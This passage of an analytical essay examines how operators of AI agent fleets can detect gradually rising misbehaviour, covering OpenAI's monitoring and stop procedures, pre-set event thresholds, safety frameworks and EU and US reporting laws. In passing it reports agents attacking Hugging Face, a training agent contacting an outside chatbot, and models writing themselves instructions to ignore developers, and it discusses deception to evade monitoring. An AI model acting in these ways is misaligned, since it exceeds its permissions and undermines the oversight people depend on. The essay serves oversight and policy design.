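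OpenAI says the first safeguards for its long-running model were deliberately conservative, and that it has since tuned them to interrupt users less without weakening them. Normalisation could look the same to outsiders. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by running both versions of the safeguards on the same known cases and publishing how many each caught.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring every training run in which models used tools. After the attack, it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This stricter policy is only weak evidence against normalisation, because an organisation is most likely to relax its standards during quiet periods, not after a serious incident.

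A simpler explanation for some failures is that the controls were never strong enough. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Either could cause failures without anyone gradually accepting more misbehaviour. Normalisation is still a plausible risk for operators of agents, but the public evidence does not show that it has caused any particular failure.

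### Deciding on limits in advance

An operator can make normalisation harder by writing down the limits and the responses before there is an alarm. In 2023 the UK government described this practice for frontier AI: companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one, and prepare to pause if the measures are not in place. The example fleet's operator could apply it to event counts:

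| Trigger | Minimum response | When the slow rise would typically reach it |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM alarm | Investigate | Around day 50 |
| 90 events in 30 days | Remove permissions from the riskiest sessions | Around day 65 |
| 120 events in 30 days | Roll back, or stop all but essential work | Around day 115 |
| 150 events in 30 days | Halt until the cause is known | Around day 165 |

These totals apply to a fleet whose use and mix of work stay constant. A growing fleet would need limits on observed events relative to expected ones, as well as a limit on total harm.

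The plan should also specify what happens if the investigation is inconclusive. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A slow rise takes longer than that to investigate, but a similar rule could put the restriction into effect if nobody has found a harmless explanation after ten days.

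Every exception should have an end date, and someone who does not depend on the agents' output should approve any renewal. The same person should review changes to the limits, the baseline and the definition of an event. When the definition changes, the operator should count events under both the old and new definitions for at least a few months, so that the reviewer can see whether the agents have improved or only the definition has changed.

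### What operators have published

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks for their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what such frameworks share, including a commitment to halt development if a model gains dangerous capabilities before suitable safeguards are ready. They also share a timetable for evaluations, which may continue after release. The common elements do not include a limit on how often agents misbehave in use, though individual policies differ.

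OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also ties its main thresholds to capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed the level at which it had promised to "halt further development".

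In August OpenAI said it had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach that level for cyberattacks. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. Even with a limit fixed in advance, somebody has to decide whether a model has passed it, which is harder for a broad capability than for a count of events.

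OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review required between stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the document and describes the response to one incident. On 20 September an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

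The August rule would have allowed 30 minutes for that decision, if it applied to this kind of alert. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Most of the delay in September therefore came between the alert and the end of the job's work. If people were still deciding what to do, a faster way to stop the model would have saved little of that time by itself.

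One step in the November document is close to a check for a trend. Before releasing one of its most capable models, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed, 日本時事新聞 reports. The newspaper mentions no baseline for this comparison and no rate that would delay a release. The other triggers it describes are single events, such as a model reaching the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That documentation would be a good place for a chart of event rates.

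OpenAI also discloses misbehaviour case by case. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* allows any employee to put forward a case. Fried and Sabin report that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. The first six reports included 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, for example to ignore developers' messages. Without the number of summaries OpenAI searched, or a count from an earlier period, readers cannot tell whether this behaviour is becoming more common.

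### Legal duties

In medical device law, a trend can already trigger a duty to report. Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects. The duty applies if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable risks to people. Manufacturers compare the incidents with the frequency they had foreseen, and must specify the statistical method and observation period in their monitoring plan.

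The example fleet's operator could follow the same procedure, for example by stating that it expects 60 events in 30 days and will report any count of 74 or more. A count that high would occur by chance in slightly under 5% of periods. In the slow rise, the count would have about a 30% chance of reaching 74 in the first 30 days and more than a 90% chance in the next 30, even if no single event were serious.

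The EU AI Act has no equivalent. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout a system's life. A provider could use these data to look for a rising rate, but the article does not require it to report one. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition depends mainly on harm that has already occurred and leaves out near-misses. The deadline is 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

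Both articles cover only high-risk systems, and many coding and office agents are not in that category. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so an operator has to check the amended dates for its type of system.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also focuses on single incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The only kind of incident that does not require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The deception itself must show the increased risk, so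 a doubling in the number of minor deceptions would not obviously qualify. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a trend, but the law does not require them to include event rates.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the Act's thresholds for training cost and computing power cannot capture the risk from agents, which depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. It also argues that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting incidents, and proposes making reports less burdensome to file. A duty to report trends could create a similar incentive, since a company that counts few events has little to report. Article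 88 only partly limits this problem, because manufacturers have to commit to a method in advance but still do the counting themselves.
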